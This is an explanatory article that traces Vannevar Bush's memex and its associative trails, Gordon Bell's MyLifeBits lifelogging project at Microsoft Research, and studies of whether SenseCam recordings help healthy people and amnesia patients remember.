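# From Vannevar Bush's memex to lifelogging and linked notes: Gordon Bell's MyLifeBits and later personal knowledge tools

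## What was the memex, and how were its trails meant to work?

The memex was an imaginary desk that would hold one person's books, papers and letters on microfilm, bring any page onto a screen in moments, and let the owner join items into lasting sequences called associative trails. Vannevar Bush (1945) described it in the Atlantic Monthly article *As We May Think*. Nobody built one, but Gordon Bell's MyLifeBits project at Microsoft Research later used it as the model for recording a whole life, and a group of note-taking programs adopted its links. Both produce what is now called a personal archive, which is everything a person has stored about their own life and work, whether they chose to save it or a device recorded it automatically.

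Bush was an electrical engineer who built calculating machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated about six thousand American scientists. He presented the essay as an answer to what those scientists should do next, though he had written it before the war work began. *Emanuel Goldberg, Electronic Document Retrieval, And Vannevar Bush's Memex* (Buckland, 1992) dates the original text to 1939.

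### The trouble with filing

Bush thought research was growing faster than anyone could consult it. He gave the example of Gregor Mendel, whose laws of genetics were lost for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to understand and extend it. Bush was sure that the same thing was still happening. He blamed methods of looking things up that dated from the age of sailing ships, rather than the amount scientists published. Shrinking the record onto microfilm would save space and money, but it would not help a scholar who could find only one good idea a week.

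Bush blamed filing systems for much of the difficulty of finding records. A library or an office files each item alphabetically or numerically, and the searcher works down from class to subclass. Each item is in only one place unless someone makes duplicates. The searcher has to know the filing rules and, after finding one item, has to start again on another path to find the next. The mind, Bush said, moves directly from one thing to another by association. He did not expect a machine to match the mind's speed or flexibility in doing this, but he thought its records could be more permanent because film does not fade the way memories do.

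Buckland, a professor of library studies, thinks this shows a poor grasp of what indexes do. A good classification scheme brings related material together, and cross-references lead the reader from one heading to another. The criticism is fair, as Bush's description suits an office filing cabinet better than a well-kept catalogue. But Bush wanted to keep connections that a catalogue has no place to record, such as one reader's discovery, while working on a particular question, that a table of physical constants helped to explain a medieval battle.

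### The desk

From outside, the memex would look like an ordinary desk with slanting translucent screens on top, a keyboard, and some buttons and levers. Film would take up a small part of the inside and machinery the rest. The owner would buy most of the contents ready-made on microfilm (books, pictures, newspapers, periodicals) and insert them. To add anything else, such as a letter, a photograph or a page of handwriting, the owner would lay it on a transparent plate on the desktop and press a lever, and the desk would photograph it onto the next blank space on the film.

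To read a book, the owner taps its code on the keyboard, and the title page appears on a screen. One keystroke brings up the code book, which is also on film, though Bush expected people to remember the codes they used often. A lever turns the pages. Pushing it slightly to the right runs through the book one page at a time, just slowly enough to recognise each page. Pushing it further skips ten pages at a time, and further still skips a hundred. Pushing it left goes backwards. The desk has several viewing positions, so the owner can leave one item up while calling up another. The owner can also write notes in the margins with a stylus.

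Bush estimated that an owner who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill the desk, so the owner could be "profligate" and put in anything. This fits his estimate that improved microfilm could pack a million volumes into one end of a desk. If each volume has 400 pages, that is 400 million pages, which would take about 220 years to add at that rate.

### Building a trail

Bush considered the features described so far conventional, apart from better gadgets. He said the memex's essential feature was that any item could be made to call up another.

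To join an encyclopedia article to a page in a history book, the owner names the trail, enters the name in the code book and types it on the keyboard. The two items appear side by side, each with a row of blank code spaces at the bottom and a pointer marking one of them. He taps a single key to join the items permanently. The trail's code word then appears in both marked spaces, and next to it, out of view, the desk adds a set of dots for a photocell to read. The dots on each item give the index number of the other. From then on, whenever either item is on a screen, he can press a button below the code space to bring up the other.

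After joining many items in this way, the owner can use the page-turning lever to go through the whole trail as if the pages were bound into a new book. An item can belong to any number of trails. Bush did not explain how an item in the middle of a trail points both back and forward; presumably each join takes up its own code space.

Bush's example is a man studying why the short Turkish bow apparently beat the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. He has dozens of books and articles that might help. He finds a sketchy encyclopedia article, then a relevant passage in a history, and ties them together. He continues linking items, sometimes adding a comment of his own. When he sees that the springiness of the available materials had a lot to do with it, he branches off onto a side trail through textbooks on elasticity and tables of physical constants, and adds a page of his own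 longhand analysis.

Several years later, the memex's owner is talking to a friend about how peoples resist even innovations that matter greatly to them. He remembers that the Europeans never adopted the Turkish bow. He looks up his trail on the subject in the code book, taps a few keys and runs through it, stopping at the interesting parts. Then he has the desk photograph the whole trail and gives the copy to his friend, who puts it into his own memex and links it to a more general trail.

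The friend receives a trail with a name, an order, a branch where the inquiry changed direction, and the owner's comments, so a second person can retrace the reasoning. A single link would record only that two pages go together. Randall Trigg, a hypertext researcher, argued that links in Bush's design mainly served to build meaningful sequences, according to Landow's (1992) review of *From Memex to Hypertext*, an essay collection edited by James Nyce and Paul Kahn. Ted Nelson, who coined "hypertext" for text that branches and need not run in one order, read Bush the same way and regarded the fixed order as a limitation. In *As We Will Think*, Nelson (1972) observed that a reader on one of Bush's trails has no choices except where two trails cross. He attributed the fixed order to Bush's interest in microfilm and thought computers could do without it.

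Bush expected people to share their trails. He imagined encyclopedias that came with trails running through them, and physicians who followed a trail from an earlier, similar case. A historian could lay a "skip trail" over a long chronology that stopped only at the important events. Bush also foresaw a profession of "trail blazers" who would enjoy making useful paths through the common record, and he thought a master's disciples would inherit the scaffolding of the work along with its results.

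Buckland doubts that any of this would have worked. He sees a trail as a kind of index term: the owner makes up a heading, such as the superiority of the Turkish bow, and marks the documents that seem relevant to it. Judgements of relevance differ between people and shift as a person learns, so one owner's trails would suit nobody else, and would suit the owner only until he learned something new. The comparison with index terms leaves out the order and commentary that a trail carries, but the objection about relevance is harder to answer. In Bush's invented example, the trail stays useful when the question changes from why the bow was better to why people refuse better things, and it makes sense to a friend. Only use could show whether real people's trails keep their value for years, or for anyone else.

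### Recording and linking

Before describing the memex desk, *As We May Think* describes new ways of making records, a separate idea that is easily confused with the memex. The "camera hound of the future" wears a camera a little larger than a walnut on his forehead. It takes pictures three millimetres square, sets its own exposure and holds film for a hundred shots. A square of fine lines on one lens of his glasses shows what is in the frame, and a cord down his sleeve trips the shutter. He can also dictate to a machine that types. Bush proposed to make it by combining two existing devices, the Vocoder, which moved keys in response to speech, and the stenotype, a shorthand keyboard. As a scientist walks around the laboratory taking pictures and making remarks, the equipment stamps the time on both so that he can match them later.

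Later builders took up Bush's ideas of the camera and the trails unevenly. The camera led to lifelogging, the automatic and continuous recording of one's daily life with cameras, sensors and software. Linked-note programs, which let users link any note to any other, follow from the trails.

Lifelogging goes further than Bush did. The man wearing his walnut-sized camera squeezes a cord when he sees something "worthy of the record". He has only a hundred exposures, so he has to choose each picture. Bush thought the only fantastic thing about the camera was the number of pictures people would take with it. The ambition of total capture, recording as much as possible in case someone wants it later, draws more on his calculations about storage than on his camera.

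Of the two ideas, linking seems to have mattered more to Bush. In *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex*, Barnet (2008) compared the 1939, 1945 and 1967 versions of the essay and found that the camera and the Vocoder had disappeared by the last. The paragraphs on the artificiality of indexing and on the mind's associations are the only block of text that appears word for word in all three.

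### What machines could think, and what people could forget

Bush distinguished creative thought from repetitive thought, and he counted both arithmetic and formal logic as repetitive. He thought it would be easy to build a device from relay circuits that took in premises and produced one valid conclusion after another at the turn of a crank. People might some day check everyday arguments by machine as confidently as a shop enters sales on a cash register, he suggested, but they would still have to choose the data and decide what to do with them. He said that mathematicians are often bad at figures and are distinguished by their intuitive judgement about which manipulation to try.

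Bush also wrote, "For mature thought there is no mechanical substitute," and his 1945 design for the memex is consistent with that view. The desk would link two items and retrieve them later, but its owner would have to notice the connection between them. In Bush's example, the owner is studying bows used in the Crusades and has to recognize that the elasticity of materials is relevant.

In the closing paragraphs, Bush argues that civilisation has become so complex that people need to mechanise their records or they will get bogged down by overtaxing their limited memories. With better records, a person might "reacquire the privilege of forgetting" whatever he does not need at hand, with "some assurance" of finding it again if it turns out to matter. The forgetting happens in the owner's head, and nothing in the passage calls for deleting records. But the owner can safely forget something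 only if the archive can retrieve it as well as store it.

### Earlier machines and later essays

Bush based his desk on real machinery, some of it older than he acknowledged. Emanuel Goldberg, who ran the camera firm Zeiss Ikon in Dresden, had designed a machine for searching microfilm by 1927. He patented it in the United States in 1931 and built two prototypes. Each document on the film had a pattern of opaque marks beside it. The operator inserted a card punched with the pattern he wanted, and as the film ran between a lamp and a photocell, a matching document blocked all the light for an instant. Buckland thinks Bush did not know the details, partly because Bush's own machine solved the same problem more clumsily, with a bank of photocells. But Eastman Kodak, which helped pay for Bush's machine, employed scientists who were friends of Goldberg's. Buckland also finds that the Belgian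 bibliographer Paul Otlet had sketched a personal information system in 1934, including something close to hypertext.

Bush's machine was the rapid selector, which his team at MIT developed from 1938 to 1940 with $10,000 each from Kodak and National Cash Register. A flash lasting a millionth of a second let it copy a page without stopping the film. Buckland calls it a significant engineering achievement. Barnet, however, relying on the historian Colin Burke, reports that the team planned to test 60,000 items a minute, but the film deformed at such speeds and would not line up. Barnet adds that the team had paid little attention to how anyone would code the documents.

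Even a perfect selector would have been too slow for a full memex. At 60,000 items a minute, it would take more than four and a half days to run once through 400 million pages. Bush knew of a better method from telephone exchanges, where each digit narrows the search so the machine never has to run through all the lines. He did not work out in the essay how a desk full of microfilm would do the same, and he admitted ignoring "technical difficulties of all sorts".

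Bush returned to the memex in "Memex II" (1959), "Science Pauses" and "Memex Revisited" (1967). In 1945, the great merit of trails was that they did not fade. In the later versions, as Barnet describes them, trails grow stronger with use and fade without it, and the memex tracks its owner's habits of association and extends them. It could also search for a new trail while the owner was away. Bush took the idea from Claude Shannon's mechanical mouse, which got through a maze once by trial and error and then ran it without mistakes. A memex that adapts would partly answer Buckland's complaint that trails go stale. But fading would also be a drawback, because the man who built the Turkish bow trail left it unused for several years before he needed it.

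"Memex II" goes further and proposes that the machine would reshape its owner's brain as he worked with it, an idea Bush had dropped by 1967. He still excluded machines from the part of thinking where the thinker becomes an artist. He had also begun to think about death, and suggested that a son might inherit the memex his father had refined over decades and continue from there. By this time his writing had lost almost all its engineering detail. Bush never took up digital computing, and he died in 1974.

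Other people built Bush's linking on computers. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse and built an early working hypertext system, wrote to Bush about his plans in 1962 and told Barnet decades later that Bush had inspired him. Nelson presented hypertext as a more general form of Bush's trail. The web's connection to Bush is less direct, since Tim Berners-Lee wrote his first linking program in 1980 without knowing this work. Bush's fame is also a poor measure of his influence. According to Landow, Linda Smith classified citations of the essay and found that few of the people who cited it showed much grasp of what Bush had proposed.

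## How did MyLifeBits record and search Gordon Bell's life?

MyLifeBits put Gordon Bell's papers, email, photographs, phone calls and web browsing into a single database and tried to make all of it searchable. Bell was an American computer engineer who ran research and development at the Digital Equipment Corporation, where he was responsible for the first minicomputers, and who joined Microsoft in 1995. Two Microsoft colleagues, Jim Gemmell and Roger Lueder, built the software. Bell's website, *Gordon Bell*, dates the project from about 1998 to 2007, which includes some years of scanning before the software existed.

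### From paper to folders

In 1998 Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Bell for his books so that he could scan them for an online library. Bell already wanted to get rid of his paper. In *Total Recall: How to Have It All*, an interview for Microsoft Research, he told Rob Knies (2009) that he also had in mind Bill Gates's prediction that people would someday record everything they saw and heard. Bell called the resulting archive CyberAll.

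CyberAll took up 16 gigabytes (GB), or about $160 worth of disk, when Bell (2001) described it in *A Personal Digital Store*. Getting material into it cost far more, since commercial services charged around a dollar to scan a page or a photo. Making a clean, editable copy of a page could easily take ten minutes.

Bell kept everything in ordinary Windows folders, two or three levels deep, and gave his files long descriptive names. If he expected to look for a photo in several places, he put a copy or a shortcut in each. A picture from France might go in folders for the 1997 trip, French mountains and mountains in general, plus a fourth if it showed a sunset. Bush had complained about such duplicates in filing systems.

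Bell had decided against a database because he thought that keywords and columns would take too much work to maintain, that any database format would become obsolete, and that ordinary text search would meet most personal needs. A slide in Bell, Gemmell and Lueder's *Realizing Memex… Digital Capture, Storage, and Utilization of All Personal Information* (2008) quotes his reply when Gemmell suggested one: "I don't need no stinkin' database!" But he soon had more than 30,000 files and could not remember their names or where he had put them. Gemmell said in a feature on Microsoft's news site (Microsoft, 2009) that Bell had "created this big mess for himself". Gemmell and Jim Gray, a database researcher in the same laboratory, persuaded him to change his mind, and work on MyLifeBits began in late 2001.

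### Four principles and a database

Gemmell, Bell and colleagues (2002), in *MyLifeBits*, presented the new system as an attempt to fulfil Bush's idea, and gave four principles for it.

1. Collections and search should replace a strict hierarchy of folders. Pictures of a sister's birthday belong under birthdays, under favourite pictures and under her name, so the user should be able to put an item in several collections, or in none.
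2. The user should be able to look at the same material in several ways, such as a list, a grid of small images or a timeline.
3. Adding comments should be easy, because a text search cannot find a photo that has no words attached. The date on an old picture of former colleagues may mean nothing to its owner, but a label saying that it shows a farewell lunch for an intern brings back the occasion.
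4. Anything the user makes out of stored items should keep two-way links to them. Ted Nelson calls this transclusion. Someone looking at a photo can find the slide show that uses it, and someone watching the slide show can go back to the original, uncropped photo.

By the time of a second paper, *MyLifeBits* (Gemmell, Bell and Lueder, 2006), the database handled 25 types of item, including documents, contacts, events, photos and music. It ran on SQL Server, Microsoft's database program. All items shared about 20 attributes, and contacts had 62 more, such as date of birth. These attributes are metadata, or data about an item, such as its time, place, author or the people in it.

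MyLifeBits connected items in two ways, by typed links and by time. A typed link recorded how two items were related. For example, a "person in photo" link joined a contact to a picture, and a "comment" link joined a spoken remark to a document. The software could also match items recorded at the same time, without a link. If Bell's GPS receiver logged his position when his camera took a picture, the software could work out where he took it. Gemmell and his co-authors credited this idea to Bush, who had proposed matching photographs to dictated remarks by time.

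MyLifeBits used collections instead of folders. The collections formed a directed acyclic graph, meaning that an item or collection could have any number of parent collections, but no collection could contain itself, directly or indirectly. Bell could therefore put his picture of a French mountain in three collections without copying it.

### What went in

The software saved a copy of every web page Bell visited. It also captured his instant-messaging sessions, telephone calls and meetings, the radio and television he played, and all his mouse and keyboard activity. Bell and Gemmell wrote in Scientific American in March 2007 that it also recorded the files he opened, the songs he played, the searches he ran and which windows were at the front of his screen. A portable GPS device sent it his location, and an armband logged his steps, heart rate and calories. Bell realised in 2005 that he had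 more than an archive of documents. He compared it to a transaction-processing system, the sort of database a bank uses to log every payment, but for the events of his life.

Someone still had to scan the paper. Victoria Rozycki helped to digitise Bell's media, and he had an assistant whose office computer held a copy of the archive. Few other people could have had that much help.

Gemmell and colleagues published an inventory of the archive as it stood in November 2005:

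| Type of item | Number | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 1,303 | 61.3 |
| Audio | 5,083 | 12.2 |
| Pictures | 43,812 | 8.8 |
| TIFF files (mostly scans) | 3,832 | 7.9 |
| Web pages | 70,918 | 5.7 |
| PDF files | 3,527 | 4.9 |
| PowerPoint presentations | 1,815 | 4.5 |
| Word-processor documents | 13,764 | 1.2 |
| Other | 5,046 | 0.9 |
| Email text | 97,271 | 0.3 |
| Total as published | 245,371 | 107.6 |

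The rows add up to 246,371 items, so the published table must contain a misprint. Video made up about half a percent of the items and 57 percent of the space. Email and web pages together made up more than two thirds of the items and took up 6 GB. By January 2008 the archive had grown to about 460,000 items and 219 GB.

The SenseCam, the best-known part of the project, contributed less to this total than its fame suggests. It is a Microsoft Research camera, worn around the neck, that takes photos automatically when a timer or sensor triggers it, for example when the light changes because the wearer has walked into another room. Bell dated its arrival to 2003, both in his slides and in the Knies interview, where he said that he and Gemmell had received one of the first, though some press accounts date his use of an automatic camera to 2000. He called the SenseCam an icon and "a mixed blessing",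 because people took it to be the whole project, and said that he and Gemmell did not use it to record their daily activities.

The Scientific American article gives a different impression, saying that Bell wears the camera to keep a visual record of his day. The inventory is more consistent with what he told Knies. At one photo every 40 seconds, the rate Bell later gave, the camera would take 1,080 pictures in a twelve-hour day. All the pictures in the archive in November 2005, including family snapshots and scans, would amount to about 40 such days.

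### Did it have trails?

Bell told the Los Angeles Times, in *Turning Your Life Into Bits, Indexed* (2005), "I think we've got the Memex dream down." He was right in several respects. MyLifeBits stored a person's records, letters and the few books he had digitised in one place, and let him add typed or spoken comments to any item and link it to any other. It also did things Bush had not planned for, such as searching by the words inside a document.

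MyLifeBits's closest equivalent to the associative trails Bush described was the "story", which Gemmell and colleagues presented in 2002 as an extension of trails. To make one, the user ran a search, dragged items from the results into a sequence, and added captions, speech or music. The finished story was a slide show or a sheet of parallel timelines. Clicking on a picture in it brought up everything else linked to that picture.

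MyLifeBits linked a story to each of its items but stored their order only in the story's layout file. Someone who found the third picture could get to the story, but not directly to the fourth picture. In Bush's memex, each item carried the code of the next. The examples of stories were photo albums, highlight reels and presentations, made afterwards to show to somebody, whereas Bush's researcher builds his trail while he is still working out why the Turkish bow was better. Neither paper describes copying a story and its links into another person's archive. The 2006 paper mentions simple tools for making slide shows and timelines, and predicts that people would use their archives more if programs helped them put together trip diaries, but it describes search as the most critical requirement.

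### A terabyte for a lifetime

The case for keeping everything started from the price of disks. In 2002 Gemmell and colleagues calculated that to fill a terabyte (1,000 GB) in a year, a person would have to save, each day, 9,800 photos, 2,900 documents, or 26 hours of audio. Only video would easily fill the space, at four hours a day. They concluded that for everything else the delete command might become obsolete, since the user's time spent deleting an item would cost more than storing it. The 2008 slides turned this into a rule, "Nothing should be deleted".

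Bell's archive, excluding video, grew by about half a gigabyte a month. At twice that rate, an 80-year lifetime would take up 960 GB (1 GB × 12 months × 80 years), just under a terabyte.

By 2006 Gemmell and colleagues doubted that one terabyte could hold a whole life. They had begun to record things in case they wanted them later, and a brief experiment in recording television programmes had produced nearly two terabytes. A person who wore a SenseCam or recorded every meeting would also need well over one terabyte. They decided that a terabyte would hold a life "at 20th century resolutions and quantities". In the 2008 slides, practical everyday capture, including SenseCam pictures and an hour of good audio a day, came to 2.8 terabytes over 82 years. Ten hours of video a day, at half a gigabyte an hour, came to 152 terabytes.

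At 81, Bell told Business Insider, in *This Microsoft legend has a mind-blowing theory…*, that he and his colleagues had guessed a terabyte would hold everything a person saw or heard. He was being hard on himself, because his 2001 article had estimated that storing everything a person sees in a lifetime would take 100 terabytes. The smaller figure never included continuous video. He had misjudged how much people would want to record once they could.

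### Finding a forgotten document

Gemmell and colleagues illustrated the value of extra recording with the example of a user who wants to find a document but cannot remember its title, its author or any word in it. He does remember looking at it on a trip to Boston the year before, so he selects a point from that trip in his GPS record to get the date. He then searches for everything that happened that day, and the results include a log entry for editing the document, with its name. An ordinary text search would have needed a word from the document, but here he might search by anything he remembers about the day, such as an appointment, hot weather or a screen crowded with open windows. The researchers concluded that the more the system logs, the better the chance of having a "memory hook" that leads to the item.

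The Boston search is a made-up case, but the authors also listed real ones. They identified a tile from an old home renovation by finding the contractor's invoice. They used a caller's name to find when a phone call took place, then used that time to find the web page that had been on the screen during the call. Bell gave his doctors the records of a heart bypass from 25 years earlier and found a photograph of a dead friend for a newspaper obituary.

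These uses are believable, and some of them mattered, but the system's builders chose which successes to describe. The papers do not report how often searches failed, or how many of the successful ones would have worked just as well with the desktop search programs then on sale.

### What the builders learned

Although MyLifeBits put search first, its "killer app" turned out to be the screensaver, which needs no query. The MyLifeBits team had noticed that the collection was so large that its owner forgot most of what was in it, and people don't search for things they have forgotten. The screensaver showed random photos and short video clips and invited viewers to comment on them or rate them. In a family room this became a game, with children wondering what would come up next. Before the screensaver, the team almost never watched their videos.

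Labelling remained a chore. Bell had warned in 2001 that people with so many documents were becoming filing clerks, and five years later he and his colleagues admitted that they were "still asking the user to become a filing clerk". They improved the tools but concluded that software had to do more of the work. Full-text search could not replace labelling, because many items could be found only through some other attribute. Bell, Gemmell and Lueder had gone further in *Challenges in using lifetime personal information stores* (2004), writing that without higher-level knowledge about the contents, the raw bits "may be completely unusable".

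The MyLifeBits team also partly changed its mind about hierarchy. Flat labels worked badly on a large collection, while a hierarchy let the user broaden or narrow a search sensibly. Most people lack the skill to design a good hierarchy, so the team experimented with ready-made classifications that users could download, including a list of several hundred document types, from wills to report cards. Buckland's defence of library classification against Bush supports much the same conclusion.

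One of the paper's authors lost four months of saved web pages when his hard drive failed. He and his co-authors called this "a severe emotional blow", perhaps like losing memories. Months later he was still searching for pages before realising they were gone. The authors had also begun visiting web pages just to make sure they had a copy. This shows that they had come to depend on the archive, but it is weaker evidence that the archive was worth having, since people can come to depend on things they used to manage without.

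### *Total Recall* and digital immortality

Bell and Gemmell's book *Total Recall* (2009), published in paperback as *Your Life, Uploaded*, drew on the experiment to predict that three trends, in digital recording, storage and search, would together give everyone what they called e-memory. Bell had come to think of his biological memory as a set of web addresses pointing to records in the computer, and Gemmell told Knies that being unable to recall something would become the exception.

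Bell and Gemmell expected each person to carry a complete medical record that sensors continuously updated. Their Scientific American article had suggested that such data might give warning of a heart attack. At work, people would have every letter and article available wherever they were. Gemmell expected learning to change because people could search everything they had ever read on a topic at once, and Bell told his grandchildren to keep all their homework. Gemmell also hoped people would come to understand themselves better. A father looking back at a recording of time with his daughter, for example, might see that he could have handled it better. Gemmell told Knies that the wide adoption of all this was "inevitable".

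The book tells readers they will become "the librarian, archivist, cartographer, and curator" of their own lives. A review on a university faculty blog, *total recall* (2010), objected that the authors showed no sign of having talked to a librarian, archivist or curator. The phrase also seems inconsistent with their 2006 paper, in which they looked for ways to avoid becoming professional curators.

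Bell and Gray had discussed living on through an archive before the book, in *Digital Immortality* (2001), where they distinguished two forms of it. One-way immortality means preserving ideas and passing them on, which Aristotle and Mozart have already achieved. In two-way immortality, some part of the person goes on learning and can communicate with people in the future. Bell and Gray thought this would be possible within the century, beginning with avatars, programs that answer questions as a particular person would. Their example was an Einstein built at Carnegie Mellon, in which an actor answered questions by reading passages from Einstein's writings. They left open whether such a program could ever learn enough to stay current.

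In its description of *Total Recall*, on Biblio's page for the book, the publisher invites readers to imagine asking a great-grandfather's avatar whether to take a job or get married. Bell's own claim was more modest than it first sounds. He told Microsoft in 2009, "In the end, you have immortality," and explained that you have a record of where a life has been. This is one-way immortality, which diaries and letters also provide in much less detail.

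### How it ended

The project ended in 2007, two years before the book appeared. In a post for the Morgan Library in New York, which was holding an exhibition on diaries, Bell explained that the project stopped because Microsoft's product plans changed and would no longer include the database the team thought it needed.

By 2016 Bell no longer wore the camera. He told the technology columnist Mike Elgan that the whole lifelogging project "wasn't something that was bringing a lot of value to ...", as Elgan reported in CIO's *Lifelogging is dead (for now)* (2016). By Elgan's account, Bell thought he had been too early, because mobile devices could not yet record everything automatically and terabytes of data were hard to manage. Bell also said that the smartphone was already a version of the memex.

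When Business Insider interviewed him at about the same time, Bell had given up active lifelogging but still kept and indexed his email, and could reread conversations with colleagues going back to the 1980s. He was also wearing three fitness watches to check that his pacemaker was working properly. He died on 17 May 2024, according to the Computer History Museum's *C. Gordon Bell*. He may have kept saving email and heart data until then, but his 2016 comments suggest that he did not record everything to the end of his life.

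Bell had an obvious reason to record his heart data, since he had survived heart attacks in 1983 and 1996, according to Quantified Self's *Gordon Bell* (2015). He told Business Insider that he had "moved the lifelogging into a practical area". In a technical report, *Counting Every Heart Beat* (2015), he wrote that exercise, food, stress, illness and the weather all visibly affected his heart, but that he could not separate and measure any of these effects well enough to predict what it would do.

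## Does recording everything help people remember?

An archive like Bell's holds records of events, which are different from memories of them. A photo of a lunch with friends is a retrieval cue, a prompt for remembering the event. It may bring back the conversation and the mood at the table, or it may only lead the person to conclude that they must have been there. Psychologists call re-experiencing an event "remembering" and working out that it happened "knowing". Someone looking for a lost document only needs to know where it was, but someone who wants to relive a holiday needs to remember it.

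In 2007 Sellen, Fogg and colleagues complained in *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?* that there was little evidence that lifelogging helped people remember. Designers assumed, mostly on the basis of anecdotes, that more data and more kinds of data would help memory. The researchers ran an experiment with the SenseCam, which their own laboratory at Microsoft Research had developed.

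### Nineteen students with cameras

Nineteen undergraduates wore the camera from ten in the morning until six in the evening on two consecutive days. It automatically took an average of 643 pictures a day. The students also pressed a button to take pictures of their own, as if keeping a visual journal. The researchers asked for at least 40 of these a day and got between 27 and 140. They compared the two days with the days immediately before and after, when the students had no camera.

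The researchers tested each student's memory of one camera day and one ordinary day about three days later, and of the other two days about ten days later. For each half-day, the student had two minutes to write down what had happened, marking each event as remembered, known or guessed. The student then put ten photos in order and had two more minutes to add events. For a camera day, the photos were the student's own, either all taken automatically or all taken deliberately. For an ordinary day, they came from another student's camera.

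Four students gave incomplete answers, which left fifteen. The researchers decided that ten days was too short to show much forgetting, so they tested ten of the fifteen again at four months. Their published recall results are for those ten.

Students remembered more additional events after looking at their own photos than after looking at someone else's. Silva, Pinho and colleagues put the gain at about two events in *A critical review of the effects of wearable cameras on memory*. To the researchers' surprise, automatic photos helped students remember more events than photos they had chosen to take. One explanation the researchers offered is that people photograph events they would remember anyway, so the photos add little. The SenseCam also has no viewfinder, which made deliberate pictures hard to frame.

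This result supports automatic capture, but it is less informative about capturing everything. Each test used only ten photos, which software had chosen for their clarity, distinctive colours and faces.

Students also remembered more about days when they wore the camera than about ordinary days, even before they saw any photos. After four months, they remembered almost nothing about the ordinary days. Many recalled people commenting on the camera, so its novelty probably made the days they wore it stand out. The researchers could not check whether the events students reported had really happened.

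Photos seemed to help students know what had happened for longer than they helped them remember it. At four months, students' own photos prompted about as many "know" answers as they had at three days, while the number for ordinary days fell. The number of extra events remembered also appeared to fall, but the decline was not statistically significant. Sellen and a colleague later cited this experiment as showing that the power of images to help people recollect dropped rapidly after only three months. The experiment had no three-month test, so the claim seems to rest on the four-month one, and ten people are too few to settle the matter.

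### Other tests on healthy adults

Few people would look through 643 pictures to recall one day, so researchers have also tried short reviews. In *The effects of end-of-day picture review*, Finley, Brewer and Benjamin (2011) had 12 undergraduates wear a SenseCam for five days and watch a random selection of the day's pictures on two of the evenings. They tested the students after one, three and eight weeks. Pictures from the reviewed days got an average recognition rating of 3.55 on a seven-point scale, against 3.25 for the other days, and prompted accounts about 11 percent longer. These gains are small and come from the two of six measures that showed the most benefit, and the longer accounts may not be more accurate.

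Silva and colleagues also describe a much larger experiment, in which 144 young adults carried out unusual actions during a walk and tried to recall them a week later. Those who had reviewed SenseCam images soon after the walk recalled 74 percent, compared with 69 percent for those who had reviewed a diary and 68 percent for those with no aid, but the differences were not significant. Silva and colleagues object that nobody saw the images during the final test, when a cue would have been most useful. This objection is fair, but the result suggests that looking through the day's photos once will not fix the day in memory.

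Photos worked better as cues at the time of recall. In *Supporting older and younger adults’ memory for recent everyday events*, participants tried to recall events from two weeks earlier, using either a title they had written for the event or that title and SenseCam images. The images increased recall in both age groups. This comparison is more useful than showing people a stranger's photos because it shows what the images add to a few written words.

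Adding other kinds of data has mixed effects. In another experiment that Silva and colleagues describe, 18 adults recorded images and GPS locations for two weeks and took a memory test five weeks later. Seeing images and locations together led to more detailed recall than having no aid, while seeing images alone did not. But people who saw only images said they truly remembered a higher proportion of the events they recalled. The locations apparently helped people work out what they had done more than relive it.

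The closest thing to a test of total capture involved one healthy man who had worn a SenseCam every day for two and a half years and collected almost 2.6 million images. When researchers showed him 50 randomly chosen events, he recollected seven (14 percent). Silva and colleagues warn that nobody has published a full account of this case. Many of the other 43 events may have been too ordinary to be worth remembering, but an archive that records everything will consist largely of such events.

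Reviewing photos can also distort memory. Chow and Rissman (2017), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms of real-world autobiographical memory retrieval*, describe an experiment in which museum visitors wore cameras and looked at their photos two days later. The researchers mixed in pictures of exhibits the visitors had not seen. After another two days, the visitors were more likely to say they had seen those exhibits. An archive of a person's own photos would not normally contain such pictures, but one that also held friends' photos might.

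Reviewing photos, even accurate ones, can make people forget what the photos leave out. Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018), in *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, took people on a campus tour to see objects in various places, then used photos to help them practise recalling half of the objects from half of the places. People later recalled more of the practised objects, but they recalled fewer of the other objects from those places than of the objects from places they had not practised at all. A program that picks the highlights of someone's day could therefore weaken their memory of the rest.

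### People with memory loss

Chow and Rissman concluded that the benefits are clearest for people with memory loss. The first well-known case was "Mrs B", a 63-year-old woman with amnesia after limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. She wore a SenseCam to notable events, and her husband regularly tested her memory of them before she looked at the pictures again. According to Silva and colleagues, she recalled 80 percent of events with this method, 49 percent with a written diary and 2 percent with neither. Three months later she still recalled 76 percent of the events recorded with the camera.

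In *SenseCam*, Hodges, Berry and Wood (2011) called the results extremely positive, although they were assessing their own laboratory's invention. Berry, Hampshire and colleagues later scanned Mrs B's brain for *The Neural Basis of Effective Memory Therapy in a Patient*. Regions normally active when people recall their own lives responded more strongly to pictures of an event she had reviewed with the camera than to pictures of one she had reviewed in a diary. Chow and Rissman point out that this cannot prove she was remembering the event itself, because she might have been remembering the pictures.

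Other small studies gave similar results. Browne, Berry and colleagues, in *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life*, reported that a patient recalled twice as many details at six months after reviewing images as after reviewing a diary. In a study of six people with Alzheimer's disease, most recalled more with the camera. But these studies had few patients, with different conditions, and in several a spouse wrote the diary or helped run the tests. In a larger trial, researchers randomly assigned 51 people with mild Alzheimer's disease to one of three memory programmes. A week after the programme, the camera group managed everyday tasks better and had fewer symptoms of depression, but these gains had shrunk by six months.

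It can be hard to separate remembering from knowing. For example, Silva and colleagues describe a 13-year-old boy with amnesia who learned facts about a university campus by reviewing pictures from a tour. One of the places had prominent columns, and he came to believe he had visited any building with columns that he saw in a picture.

These patients did not need a record of everything. Mrs B repeatedly reviewed a few notable events, whereas Bell's rule was that nothing should be deleted.

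### Five uses for a record

In a 2010 critique, Sellen and a colleague argued that supporters of total capture rarely said what the records were for. They also distinguished five uses of memory that call for different designs.

| Use | Example | What a system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recollecting | Retracing your steps to find lost keys | Strong cues, especially images |
| Reminiscing | Looking through an album with family | Easy sharing |
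| Retrieving | Finding an old email | Good search and metadata |
| Reflecting | Noticing how your mood varies with exercise | Summaries that show patterns |
| Remembering intentions | Taking medicine on time | A reminder at the right moment |

Lifelogging systems concentrated on recollecting and retrieving. But people have more trouble remembering what they intend to do, such as taking a pill, than what they have done, and a record of the past does not remind them of their intentions.

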